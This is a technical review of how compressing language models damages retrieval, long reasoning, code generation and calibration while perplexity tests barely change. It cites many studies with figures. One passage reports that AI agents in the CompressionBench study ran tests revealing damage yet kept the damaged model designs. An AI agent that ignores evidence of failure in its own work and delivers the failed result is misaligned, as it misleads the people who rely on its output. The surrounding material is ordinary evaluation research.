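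Veličković and colleagues tested this prediction on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, using the same two kinds of string. As the strings grew longer, the model's probabilities on the two kinds became more alike, and so did their log-perplexities. The probability of continuing the 0s stayed high at most lengths, while the probability of correctly copying the final 1 collapsed. The results were noisy because the model sometimes predicted the end of its reply too early.

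The theorem proves that such strings exist, but not that they are common or that compression creates more of them. It also doesn't establish the length at which the problem begins in practice. For an approval test, it means that even near-perfect perplexity on a long input does not guarantee that the model copied or retrieved every detail correctly.

Both groups agree that averaging can hide errors. Fang and colleagues argue that the log-probabilities are sound and that the problem is which tokens are averaged. Veličković and colleagues accept that their copying proof depends mainly on averaging, and that LongPPL would not necessarily have the same weakness because it averages over far fewer tokens. But they do not think a better average is enough, because perplexity mixes confidence with correctness even for a single token.

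### How rounding damages retrieval

The same gap between perplexity and retrieval appears when developers quantize a model. In a controlled study, Sathyanarayanan and Xu quantized the activations at a single block, one of the stacked units that process the text in turn. When perplexity rose to between 1.2 and 1.5 times its original value, the models kept 95.9% of their accuracy on the copying probe but only 55.4% on the retrieval probe. Retrieval accuracy was only 27% to 46% before quantization, so the exact share retained is uncertain. A 20% to 50% rise in perplexity would also fail any ordinary approval test.

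At three bits, quantization reduced copying accuracy to 0.1% of its original level, while random noise of the same size as the rounding error reduced it to 68%. The size of the error therefore does not explain the damage. Sathyanarayanan and Xu again attribute the difference to the small values that rounding turns into zeros.

Rounding small contributions to zero is worse than adding random noise of the same size, because the errors don't cancel. To find a stored value, a model compares a query with many keys by multiplying their coordinates and adding the products. Suppose 1,000 coordinates each add 0.01 to the score of the right key, for a total of 10. Random errors of 0.01 mostly cancel, changing the total by about 0.3. Rounding all 1,000 contributions to zero also changes each one by only 0.01, but it removes the entire score of 10.

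In the most affected layer inputs of unrotated models, 4-bit rounding turned 93% to 98% of the values into zeros. These values carried 19% to 31% of the signal's energy (the sum of its squared values). After a full rotation, only 19% to 22% of the values became zero, and they carried 0.5% of the energy.

Deletion explains only part of the damage. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu quantized every layer input to six bits without rotation, deletion alone reproduced 54% of the retrieval loss in Llama-3.2-3B. In Qwen3-1.7B it reproduced all of the loss, but so did random noise of the same size. Other abilities can also fail before retrieval does. In one rotated 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell by 4% on the retrieval probe and by 32% on closed-book questions.

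### Quantized models on long inputs

These probes used short sequences. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Two 8-bit methods lost less than 1% on average across retrieval, reasoning and writing tasks. The 4-bit methods lost more, from 1.8% for AWQ to 6.9% for the "nf4" format of bitsandbytes, a default choice in popular software. Retrieval losses grew with input length, averaging 23% at 128,000 tokens with the worst method.

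The averages hide large differences between models. With nf4, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59% on a multilingual retrieval test, while Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6%. Some of Llama's loss may come from a change in how readily it answers that there is no needle, which is the right answer for some of the test's passages. Losses were also larger outside English. With nf4, they averaged 14% in other widely used languages, while no 4-bit method lost more than 4.6% in English.

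None of the five benchmarks in the study measures perplexity, so the results do not show that these models would have passed a perplexity test. Some could easily have passed, since good 4-bit formats often raise perplexity by only a few percent on short windows. An evaluator who also tested retrieval at 8,000 tokens would still have missed much of the damage.

### Compressed caches

Compressing the KV cache, the model's record of earlier text, should affect long-range retrieval most directly. When the compression is very crude, perplexity and retrieval both get worse. *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026) compared two 3-bit caches for Mistral-7B on inputs of 8,000 tokens. Simple rounding raised perplexity by 1.29 points and damaged retrieval, while the paper's own method raised it by 0.25 points and left retrieval intact.

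In *E8 Lattice Key Quantization for Low-Bit KV-Cache Compression* (2026), five models with 2-bit caches found a single hidden fact every time in inputs of up to 16,000 tokens. The competing methods also had perfect scores, which suggests that the test was too easy to distinguish them. In *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026), nearly every method with a 4-bit cache scored close to 100% when there was one fact to find. But when a 3-billion-parameter model had to return several values, the paper's own method scored 80.4% and a rival scored 89.0%.

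Longer inputs can also reveal damage that short ones don't. *WUSH-KV* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with a 2-bit cache on eight retrieval tasks. Accuracy was 97% at 4,000 tokens, close to the original model's, but fell to 57% at 128,000. Compression may not explain the whole decline, because models often do worse on longer inputs even without it. *D-Quant* (2026) reports that most low-bit methods did reasonably well on short inputs but deteriorated quickly on RULER, while its own method stayed within one point of the original on average. The same methods differed much less on LongBench-E, another collection of long-text tasks. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), however, found that models with a 4-bit cache did not lose more refusals as inputs got longer.

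Another way to shrink the cache is eviction, which deletes the entries for tokens that seem unimportant. Eviction methods usually keep the most recent tokens, which are also the most useful for predicting the next one, so perplexity may change little. *AnchorKV* (2026) hid a number in a long text and found that, with caches a fifth or a tenth of the normal size, eviction methods almost never recovered the number unless it was among those recent tokens.

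When tokens are deleted can matter as much as which ones are deleted. In *When to Evict, Not What to Keep* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 98.9% on a retrieval test with its full cache and 74.7% with a very small one, even though the eviction method could take the question into account. Delaying deletion until the model had produced one token raised the score to 100%.

Deleting cache entries is even riskier before the question is available. *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* (2026) found that doing so lost 70% to 100% of the correct answers on a synthetic retrieval test, at every length from 6,000 to 125,000 tokens. Almost none were lost when the deletion method could use the question. A cache can therefore pass a test that places the question in the same prompt as the document, but fail in a chat where the user uploads a document and asks about it later.

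## Reasoning and code after compression

The answer to a retrieval test is a name or a number, but a worked solution or a program can run to thousands of tokens, and each token becomes context for the next. Perplexity does not measure how a model's earlier mistakes affect its later output, because the evaluator supplies the correct preceding text at every position.

### How errors build up

If each step of a solution has a 0.1% chance of an error that ruins the answer, a 1,000-step solution has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of avoiding such errors. If compression doubles the error rate to 0.2%, that chance falls to 14%. For a 100-step solution, it falls only from 90% to 82%.

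If the probability of the correct token falls from 0.999 to 0.998 at every step, the average NLL rises by 0.001 nats and perplexity by only 0.1%. The model would pass a gate with a 1% tolerance, although it now solves little more than a third as many of the long problems as before.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Real errors cluster at difficult steps, and many models correct some of their mistakes. Most departures from a reference solution are also harmless, since there are many ways to word a correct proof. The calculation shows how a tiny change per token could matter, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

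In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared tasks that require answers of different lengths. They quantized three Qwen3 models to an average of 2.79 or 1.88 bits per weight, then trained the quantized models to match the original models' predictions on fixed text. The table shows the average share of the original score that the six resulting models kept.

| Benchmark | Typical length of the original's answer | Score kept |
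|---|---|---|
| Nine short-answer tests | None (the model scores given options) | 86% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 130 tokens | 56% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 130 tokens | 59% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 410 tokens | 27% |
| AMC23 (competition mathematics) | 3,200 tokens | 16% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the amount of text the model has to generate, but guessing explains much of the first gap. Before the extra training, the quantized models solved none of the mathematics or programming problems but still averaged about 35% on the short-answer tests. If that 35% is subtracted as a baseline, the trained models kept about 60% of the original's margin, close to the figures for GSM8K and MBPP. Guessing can't explain the further drop on MATH-500 and AMC23, but those problems are harder as well as longer.

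*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) controls for difficulty by asking the same questions with and without a list of options, using only questions that the original model could answer both ways. After pruning, the model could still select the correct answer but no longer produce it for 39% of the questions in Swahili, 35% in Arabic, 34% in Russian and 12% in English. Some of the correct selections may be guesses, but a test that only scores given text would have counted all of these answers as intact.

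Compression can harm some text generation tasks more than others. An odd choice of word, for example, usually does less damage to a summary than to a program. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed one layer at a time from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing certain layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K and on a set of programming problems, while news summaries stayed largely stable.

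### Pruned coding models

*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) provides the clearest example of a broken model passing a perplexity test. Jha pruned mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has a large pool of subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 experts per layer and routes each token to eight. Removing experts saves memory, and a programmer may not need the ones used mainly for other subjects.

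Jha used REAP to choose most of the experts to keep. This method ranks experts by the size of their contribution on sample text, which here was mostly code. For comparison, one version kept a random half of the experts. The last two columns give the share of Python problems each model solved on its first attempt, judged by running its programs.

| Experts kept | Code perplexity | General perplexity | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
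|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (original) | 5.38 | 5.20 | 89.0% | 77.2% |
| 75%, REAP | 5.42 | 5.80 | 89.0% | 75.9% |
| 50%, REAP | 5.49 | 12.00 | 89.6% | 72.8% |
| 37.5%, REAP | 5.89 | 30.99 | 86.0% | 73.3% |
| 25%, REAP | 5.45 | 30.92 | 78.7% | 65.9% |
| 50%, random | 4.82 | – | 31.1% | 27.8% |

The randomly pruned model had better code perplexity than the original, but its HumanEval+ score was 57.9 points lower. Three random selections averaged 26.8%, so the low score was not due to one unlucky selection. The model with 25% of its experts also had better code perplexity than the one with 37.5%, but scored 7.3 points lower on HumanEval+.

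A test that allows code perplexity to rise by at most 2% would approve the random model and the model with 25% of its experts, whose perplexity rose by 1.3%. It would reject the REAP model with half its experts, whose perplexity rose by 2.1%, although that model writes better code than the other two.

General perplexity leads to the opposite error, rejecting a model that may still be useful for code. It rose by 131% when REAP removed half the experts, so the model would fail any ordinary perplexity gate. Yet the model showed no detectable loss on HumanEval+ (+0.6 points, 95% interval −3.1 to +4.3), although its MBPP+ score fell by a statistically significant 4.5 points. Someone who wanted a general assistant would be right to reject it, but a programmer short of memory might want it.

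Jha suggests that keeping a random half of the experts preserves the overall distribution of predictions, but that routing errors accumulate once the model generates its own text. Jha does not test this explanation or explain why removing half the experts would improve perplexity. The original model may have been overconfident on text it had not written, and removing experts may have made its predictions less confident.

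Perplexity worked better as a test for a second model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Keeping a random half of its experts raised code perplexity from 12.2 to 33.9 and cut the HumanEval+ score from 92.7% to 9.1%, so a perplexity test would have caught the failure. Among the five versions that kept half the experts, perplexity ordered eight of the ten pairs correctly, but it didn't indicate which versions were good enough. The best of the five had a perplexity of 18.5, 52% above the original's, yet its HumanEval+ score of 89.0% was not significantly lower than the original's.

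Those Gemma figures depend on removing the chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's turns from the model's. With the template, the original model's perplexity was 170.8 instead of 12.2, and one sample's rose from 13 to 417. The versions' ranking by perplexity was then roughly the reverse of their ranking by programming score. For the Qwen model, removing the template was misleading because it gave the original a worse perplexity than several of its pruned versions. An evaluator therefore has to check how the template affects each model family's perplexity before trusting a figure measured with or without it.

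Jha also let each model retry failed programs once, after seeing one failing test and the expected output. With this retry, the original model quantized to 2 bits solved 86.0% of the two benchmarks' 542 problems, against 85.8% for the 8-bit reference, so one repair turn removed the whole 2-bit penalty. The model with 25% of its experts gained 3.9 points more than the reference did but still finished 6.5 points behind the 2-bit model. Showing a model the expected output makes repair easier than it often is in practice, but single-attempt scores may still overstate how much a programmer who runs tests and asks for corrections loses from compression.

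*CompressionBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents can compress language models, found the same disagreement within a single compression run. As an agent based on Claude Opus adjusted and retrained a model, perplexity improved while GSM8K accuracy fell from 88% to 72%. This happened even though the benchmark measures perplexity on text that the original model generated. Agents that pruned models ran generation tests that revealed the damage, but they kept the damaged designs.

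### Longer solutions from quantized models

Reasoning models write a long chain of working before their final answer, so small changes have many chances to affect that answer. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) quantized five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest, a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, degraded most.

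| Version of the 1.5B model | MATH-500 accuracy | Average length (tokens) | LiveCodeBench accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.6% | 5,200 | 17.5% | 19,100 |
| GPTQ, 3-bit weights | 71.6% | 6,800 | 6.3% | 25,900 |
| FlatQuant, 4-bit weights, activations and cache | 66.4% | 8,000 | 7.5% | 25,400 |
| AWQ, 3-bit weights | 47.0% | 23,400 | 4.5% | 38,800 |

Quantizing only the weights, to 4 bits, largely preserved both accuracy and output length. Larger models were also less affected, and 3-bit AWQ lowered the 14B model's accuracy by only 4.0 points on average. Across 28 combinations of model and quantization method, the largest accuracy losses tended to come with the largest increases in output length.

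Lotfi and colleagues sorted the 1.5B model's wrong answers on MATH-500 by cause, using GPT-5 to classify them after checking its labels against human ones. They call an error "overthinking" if the model reaches the correct answer in its working but doesn't give it as the final answer. The original model made 72 errors, 19 of them from overthinking. The 3-bit AWQ version made 265, 139 of them from overthinking, so overthinking accounts for 62% of the additional errors.

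To find out where the extra working came from, they measured KL divergence token by token while both models processed the same text. The models differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least at mathematical symbols. The divergence was also largest where the original model was uncertain about the next token. There, a small shift in probability can lead the quantized model to recheck a correct result and start again.

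A rough example shows why perplexity would hardly change. Suppose one token in 100 offers a choice between continuing and writing "Wait", and quantization raises the probability of "Wait" from 5% to 10%. If the test text continues each time, the NLL rises by 0.054 nats at those positions and by 0.0005 nats averaged over all tokens, so perplexity rises by 0.05%. But a 5,000-token solution has 50 such choices, so the expected number of times the model writes "Wait" doubles from 2.5 to 5. Each time can add more working, which brings more of these choices.

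Lotfi and colleagues tested their explanation by making 50 hesitation words less likely during generation. On MATH-500, the 3-bit AWQ model's accuracy rose from 47.0% to 61.2%, and its average response length fell from 23,400 to 12,900 tokens. Penalizing 50 random tokens instead had almost no effect. This is good evidence that hesitation causes some of the errors, although they reported results at the best penalty strength for each model, which inflates the improvement. Even with the penalty, the model scored 24 points below the original, so much of the damage had another cause.

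Compression can sharply reduce accuracy without making solutions much longer. With 3-bit AWQ, an 8B Llama reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 44.4% to 12.2%, while its average solution length rose only from 14,500 to 14,800 tokens.

### Loops

In pruned models, the extra working often turns into repetition. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, pruned reasoning models with SparseGPT and compared them on fixed text and in free generation. The fixed text consisted of correct solutions written by the original model. At the point where the original stopped reasoning, the 7B model with 60% of its weights removed still gave the stop marker a probability of 0.92 on MATH-500.

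When the pruned models wrote their own solutions, many failed to stop within 16,384 tokens. The table covers only problems that the original 7B model had solved.

| Weights removed | Correct | Never finished | Finished with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 77.8% | 16.8% | 5.4% |

Almost all the additional failures at 60% sparsity were unfinished solutions. In 41% of the unfinished solutions, the model had already stated the correct answer, typically about 2,100 tokens in. At 50% sparsity, raising the token limit to 65,536 cut the share of unfinished solutions on AIME-25, a set of competition math problems, from 42.5% to 12.5%, but accuracy hardly changed.

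Nguyen and colleagues also measured how likely repetition is to continue once it starts. They gave the models the beginning of a correct solution, up to a point where the answer was already clear, and let them continue. After a repetitive paragraph, the chance that the next would also be repetitive was 3% for the original and 33% for the 7B model at 60% sparsity. After a paragraph with new content, the chances of repetition were 3% and 6%. Errors in generation are therefore far from independent, and the simple survival calculation leaves out this kind of failure.

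Tests on fixed text gave little warning of these loops. At points of reconsideration in a solution, the 60% model still assigned the true continuation about 15,000 times the probability of a repetition of the previous paragraph. The original model's ratio was about 300 times higher. A test that compared these two probabilities directly could therefore detect the change, but an average over ordinary text probably would not.

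Loops do not explain all of the damage. At 70% sparsity, the 7B model's probability for the stop marker fell to 0.04 on MATH-500, so even the fixed-text test showed that the model had become much worse at recognizing where to stop. Nguyen and colleagues also shifted the models' internal activations towards stopping. For a 14B model at 60% sparsity, this raised MATH-500 accuracy from 67.6% to 72.5%, recovering only about a quarter of the loss from the original's 88.4%.

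Other forms of pruning produce similar behaviour. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) removed whole layers and found models repeatedly expressing doubt about a promising step or rechecking cases they had already ruled out. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) found that some models gave the correct answer and then fell into a loop. Its evaluation counted those answers as correct, so even a direct test of accuracy can miss this looping.

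Quantization can cause loops too, but not in every model. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that 2-bit Qwen3 models often repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens, which could cancel the time saved on each token. Chen and colleagues found that 70% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers on MATH-500 ended in repetition at 2.79 bits, compared with 12% for the original model.

*Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (Jha, 2026) separated the effects of pruning and quantization in a much larger model, Ornith-1.5-122B. One version kept all 256 experts per layer at 2 bits, and the other kept 64 of those experts with their quantized weights unchanged. On 120 LiveCodeBench problems, the full 2-bit model solved 107 and never ended in a loop. The pruned model solved 71 and looped until it reached the token limit on 44. Pruning alone therefore caused the loops in this model,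 though the result may not apply to smaller ones.

### Would a perplexity test have rejected these models?

Most of the research on longer solutions and loops doesn't directly test whether perplexity misses failures in reasoning or code. Lotfi and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and Jha's study of the 122B model base their main results on accuracy, length and repetition, and don't report perplexity. Direct evidence that perplexity misses such failures comes from Jha's earlier study, *CompressionBench* and the numerical questions in *Damage Predicts Recovery*.

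A strict perplexity test would probably have rejected many of the other compressed models. In the earlier measurements, removing half the weights raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity by about 41%, and 3-bit formats raised Llama 3.1 8B's by 9% to 22%. The dramatic loops mostly appear at these levels of compression or beyond, so they are a greater risk for people who accept a large rise in perplexity to save memory.

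Ordinary 4-bit models, which a 5% perplexity tolerance often approves, usually lose less of their reasoning and coding ability. But *UNICOMP* found a clear loss in mathematics from 4-bit GPTQ, and even 8-bit quantization flipped many of Command R+'s GSM8K answers without changing its average score.

### Pruning with the model's own reasoning

Pruning methods can have the same mismatch as perplexity. The sample text that guides them, called calibration text, often comes from web pages, but most of the text a reasoning model processes is its own reasoning, which looks quite different.

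Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Accurately Pruned via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, therefore added the original model's own solutions to the calibration text. The table shows their results for a 7B reasoning model after SparseGPT removed half its weights.

| Calibration text | MATH-500 accuracy | Time to run MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 93.6% | 23 minutes | 37.4% |
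| Web pages | 74.4% | 135 minutes | 9.9% |
| Problem statements | 81.2% | 116 minutes | 22.8% |
| Problems and the model's own reasoning | 90.0% | 35 minutes | 28.3% |

The model pruned using web pages took almost six times as long as the original because it wrote much longer solutions. Adding the model's own reasoning recovered about four fifths of the accuracy lost in mathematics and two thirds of that lost in programming. Solutions from a larger 14B model worked slightly less well, with a score of 87.6% on MATH-500.

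Lucas and colleagues do not report perplexity either, but they measured how far each pruned model's internal values moved from the original's on unseen problems. Calibrating on problem statements alone preserved those values slightly better while the model read the problem, but calibrating on reasoning preserved them better throughout the much longer solution. A test that scores only text resembling the prompts could therefore favour the model that reasons worse.

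Lighter pruning sometimes does no measurable harm. Qwen3-8B scored 96.2% on MATH-500 before pruning and 97.2% after losing 30% of its weights, with calibration on its own reasoning. Monjur, Nahin and Chhabra (2026) likewise found in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* that two reasoning models could match or occasionally beat their original results after losing scattered weights, while removing whole layers did more damage.

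Pruning can still harm a model when it is calibrated on reasoning. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models*, Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026) used this calibration while removing 20% of a 7B model's main weights as whole neurons. Accuracy fell by only 1.9 points on GSM8K, but by 14 points on competition mathematics. The study does not report perplexity. The average reasoning on GSM8K also doubled in length, from 386 to 799 tokens. Most of the increase came from solutions that finished normally, so a check for loops would have missed most of it. Each token needed about 18% less computation in the pruned layers, but an average answer needed about 70% more because it had twice as many tokens.

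### Training and retrying

Developers can also train a compressed model on its own output. Chen and colleagues let their quantized models write solutions, used the original model to guide each token, and rewarded correct answers. For Qwen3-1.7B at 2.79 bits, this raised MATH-500 accuracy from 20.6% to 45.6%. Training on fixed solutions for the same number of steps raised it to only 23.2%. In Qwen3-0.6B, the share of answers that ended in repetition fell from 70% to 17%.

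These results support the view that training on fixed text had left part of the damage unrepaired. They don't isolate the cause, because the fixed-text training also lacked a reward for correct answers. The 0.6B model, which had a larger model as its teacher, scored slightly higher than its original on GSM8K, so the training probably taught it something new as well as repairing it.

A simpler remedy is to stop a looping answer and try again. In Jha's study of the 122B model, a program watched for repeated text and allowed up to three attempts per problem. On 130 new LiveCodeBench problems, this raised the pruned model's score from 89 solved to 104 without changing any weights. Restoring two experts per layer and training small corrections to the others raised it to 116. This repair was meant to stop loops, but most of its benefit came from fewer wrong final answers, which fell from 16 to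 eight. Problems left unsolved because of loops fell from nine to four.

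## Calibration after compression

Some systems use a model's probabilities as well as its answers. A program that sorts insurance claims might accept an answer if the model gives it a probability above 0.9, and pass the rest to a person. This works only if such answers are right at least nine times in ten. A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are right.

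Compression can change a model's probabilities without changing its answers. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the original model assigns two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the quantized copy assigns them 0.95 and 0.05. Both models choose the same option, but the claims program would accept only the copy's answer without a check.

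### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and n is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a probability of 0.9 and gets 48 of them right, which is 80%. It gives the other 40 a probability of 0.6 and gets 26 right, which is 65%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or eight percentage points.

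A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. The model in the example gets 74 answers right. If it gave every answer a probability of 0.74, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use its confidence to find the likely mistakes.

### How perplexity mixes accuracy with confidence

Perplexity depends on calibration, because confident mistakes raise it more than less confident ones. It also depends on accuracy, so perplexity alone cannot show which of the two has changed. Veličković and colleagues worked out the tradeoff between accuracy and calibration for single predictions, whereas their copying theorem concerns averages over long inputs.

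They consider a yes-or-no task in which the model always has the same confidence c in its answer and is right with frequency a. The correct answer has probability c when the model is right and 1 − c when it is wrong, so the average NLL, or log-perplexity, is

L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

Solving for a gives the accuracy that a model with confidence c needs in order to reach a given L:

a = (L + ln(1 − c)) / (ln(1 − c) − ln c)

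Plotting this accuracy against c gives a curve of equal perplexity. Models anywhere on the curve look the same to a perplexity test.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration gap (points) | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.953 | 10 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.99 | 14 | 0.699 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.60 | 30 | 0.551 |
| E | 0.77 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.542 |

Models A and B have the same perplexity, although B is more accurate and much too confident. For a given accuracy, L is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, and it exceeds that minimum by the KL divergence between the true frequencies and the model's probabilities. B's higher accuracy lowers L by about 0.077 nats compared with A, but its overconfidence raises L by the same amount.

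Model C is as accurate as B, but its perplexity is 22% higher than A's, so it would fail a perplexity test as a replacement for A. Its log-perplexity is slightly higher than that of a coin toss, which is 0.693. A model with a confidence of 0.99 would need an accuracy of 89.3% to match A's perplexity.

The opposite error can occur when the original is not confident enough. Model E is 13 points less accurate than D but has lower perplexity because its confidence is closer to its accuracy.

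The same tradeoff could occur when an overconfident model is compressed. If compression lowered B's confidence from 0.953 to 0.90, accuracy could fall by 2.9 points without raising perplexity. Something similar may have happened in Jha's randomly pruned coding model.

A real model's confidence varies from one answer to the next, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. But Yang and colleagues found the same effect when they applied temperature scaling to real quantized models. Temperature scaling divides a model's scores for the answer options by a constant before converting them to probabilities, which changes the model's confidence but never which option ranks first.

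On six multiple-choice tests, models quantized to 4 bits with the NF4 format averaged 69.5% accuracy, against 72.3% for the originals. The quantized models' average NLL on the correct options was 0.078 nats higher than the originals'. Temperature scaling changed none of their answers but lowered their NLL to 0.076 nats below that of the unscaled originals. An approval test based on this NLL would have rejected the quantized models before scaling and approved them afterwards.

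### Unfamiliar inputs

Veličković and colleagues expected perplexity to be least reliable on inputs unlike the training data. Training pushes a model towards high confidence on familiar inputs, where it is usually right. It may stay confident on unfamiliar inputs while making many more mistakes.

They tested this with the parity task, in which a model reads a string of zeros and ones and must output whether the number of ones is odd. They trained a small Transformer on strings of up to 16 bits for 5,000 steps and saved a copy every 100 steps. They then measured each copy's log-perplexity and accuracy (as an F1 score) on new strings of the lengths used in training and on strings of 128 bits.

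On familiar lengths, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.94, so lower perplexity nearly always meant higher accuracy. On the long strings, the correlation was positive. The most accurate copy on those strings had one of the worst perplexities and was also one of the most confident.

The experiment compares stages in the training of one small model, not an original with a compressed copy. Veličković and colleagues also chose parity because Transformers are known to struggle with it on longer inputs. Still, the experiment is a reason to be careful with perplexity on specialist or unusual text, where a difference between two models may reflect their confidence more than their accuracy.

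### Calibration error in quantized models

Early measurements suggested that quantization makes calibration worse. *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024) tested models from four families, quantized to 4 bits with GPTQ, on six sets of common-sense and science questions. Calibration error rose in most cases. The largest rise was 4.1 points, from an already high 37.8, for LLaMA-7B on HellaSwag. The model's average confidence in the true answer fell from 56.8% to 53.7%. Confidence changed most on questions where the original model had low confidence, which fits the earlier finding that answers with small margins are the most likely to flip.

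Calibration improved in some of these results. On BoolQ, for example, the calibration error of the smallest OPT model fell by 3.5 points. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, also found mixed results in five models quantized to 4 and 8 bits. Calibration tended to improve in Mistral and to stay the same or get worse in Qwen, and they judged the overall effect to be minor.

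The larger comparison by Yang and colleagues covers eight models and nine tests at 4 bits. Standard quantization methods raised ECE in 58% to 67% of the model-test pairs, compared with about half expected if quantization had no effect. The average change in ECE was small, from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 1.5. Accuracy fell more consistently, in 76% to 85% of pairs.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, provide the strongest evidence that calibration usually changes little. They measured 80 changes in ECE, covering eight models with fewer than two billion parameters, each at 8 and 4 bits on five tests. Only 11 changes had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, and about four would do so by chance. Six of the 11 were improvements. Using equivalence tests, they could show that 48 of the 80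 changes were smaller than two points and 68 were smaller than three.

ECE can be misleading, as the largest loss that Abbas and colleagues found shows. Quantizing SmolLM2-135M to 4 bits raised its ECE on BoolQ by 15.4 points, but the original model could hardly tell true statements from false ones on this test, so it had little useful confidence to lose. Quantization instead changed how often the model said "yes", which fell from 58% of answers to 19%, when the correct share was 62%. After Abbas and colleagues corrected for this shift with a single constant, the quantized model's ECE was 3.1 points lower than the original's. Users would still notice the shift towards "no", but it needs a different remedy from lost knowledge.

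Small samples can also make calibration appear to change erratically. In *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026), one biomedical model had an ECE of 15.1 points at 16 bits, 18.8 at 8 bits and 9.9 at 4 bits. These figures come from 200 questions and have no confidence intervals, so they are not good evidence that 4-bit quantization improves calibration.

### Changes that the average hides

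ECE can stay stable while a model's confidence becomes less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, which matters to a system that relies on confidence. On Yang and colleagues' six multiple-choice tests, the original models had an average confidence of 84.2% when right and 70.7% when wrong, a difference of 13.5 points. For the NF4 models the difference was 12.5 points, which makes mistakes slightly harder to find by looking for low confidence.

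The effect was much larger on SQuAD 2.0, where models judged whether a passage contained the answer to a question. After GPTQ quantization with Wikipedia as the sample text, models agreed with their originals on only 74% of these decisions. When three quarters of the sample was questions the original was unsure about, agreement rose to 85%. One model with a billion parameters caused much of the remaining disagreement, and without it the average was 94%. A developer whose system must decline unanswerable questions should therefore test that decision directly.

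Pruning can disturb calibration more than accuracy. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five models with 32 or 36 layers. Removing eight usually lowered accuracy by less than six points, but expected calibration error (ECE) often got worse and sometimes changed sharply from one removal to the next. In Qwen models, ECE improved on sentiment tests. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that confidence and accuracy both fell on these tests, narrowing the gap between them. An evaluator who looked only at ECE could wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

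### Conformal prediction

Another way to measure uncertainty is to let the model give several answers and count how many it needs. Conformal prediction does this for multiple-choice questions. To include the right answer at least 90% of the time, the evaluator takes three steps:

1. Run the model on about 1,000 questions with known answers, and record the probability it gives to each right answer.
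2. Find the threshold that about 90% of these probabilities reach. Suppose it is 0.08.
3. On each new question, keep every option with a probability of at least 0.08.

If the model gives six options probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the answer set contains the first three. The sets include the right answer at least 90% of the time on average if the new questions resemble the first 1,000. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (Shihab, Habib and Mondal, 2026) points out that this guarantee holds for any model, however damaged, if the developer finishes compressing it before using those 1,000 questions. Damage makes the sets larger, because a model that is bad at separating right options from wrong ones has to keep more options.

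*Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (2026) applied this method to 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The five tasks covered general knowledge, reading, common sense, dialogue and summaries. Each task had 2,000 questions, half of which were used to set the threshold. Every question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above". The table shows average accuracy and the average number of options in a set.

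| Version | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.1%, 3.09 options | 66.3%, 2.45 | 72.5%, 2.17 |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 43.2%, 3.19 | 67.6%, 2.53 | 73.2%, 2.18 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 46.2%, 3.11 | 66.4%, 2.35 | 69.1%, 2.22 |
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 31.1%, 3.58 | 43.7%, 2.94 | 66.6%, 2.42 |
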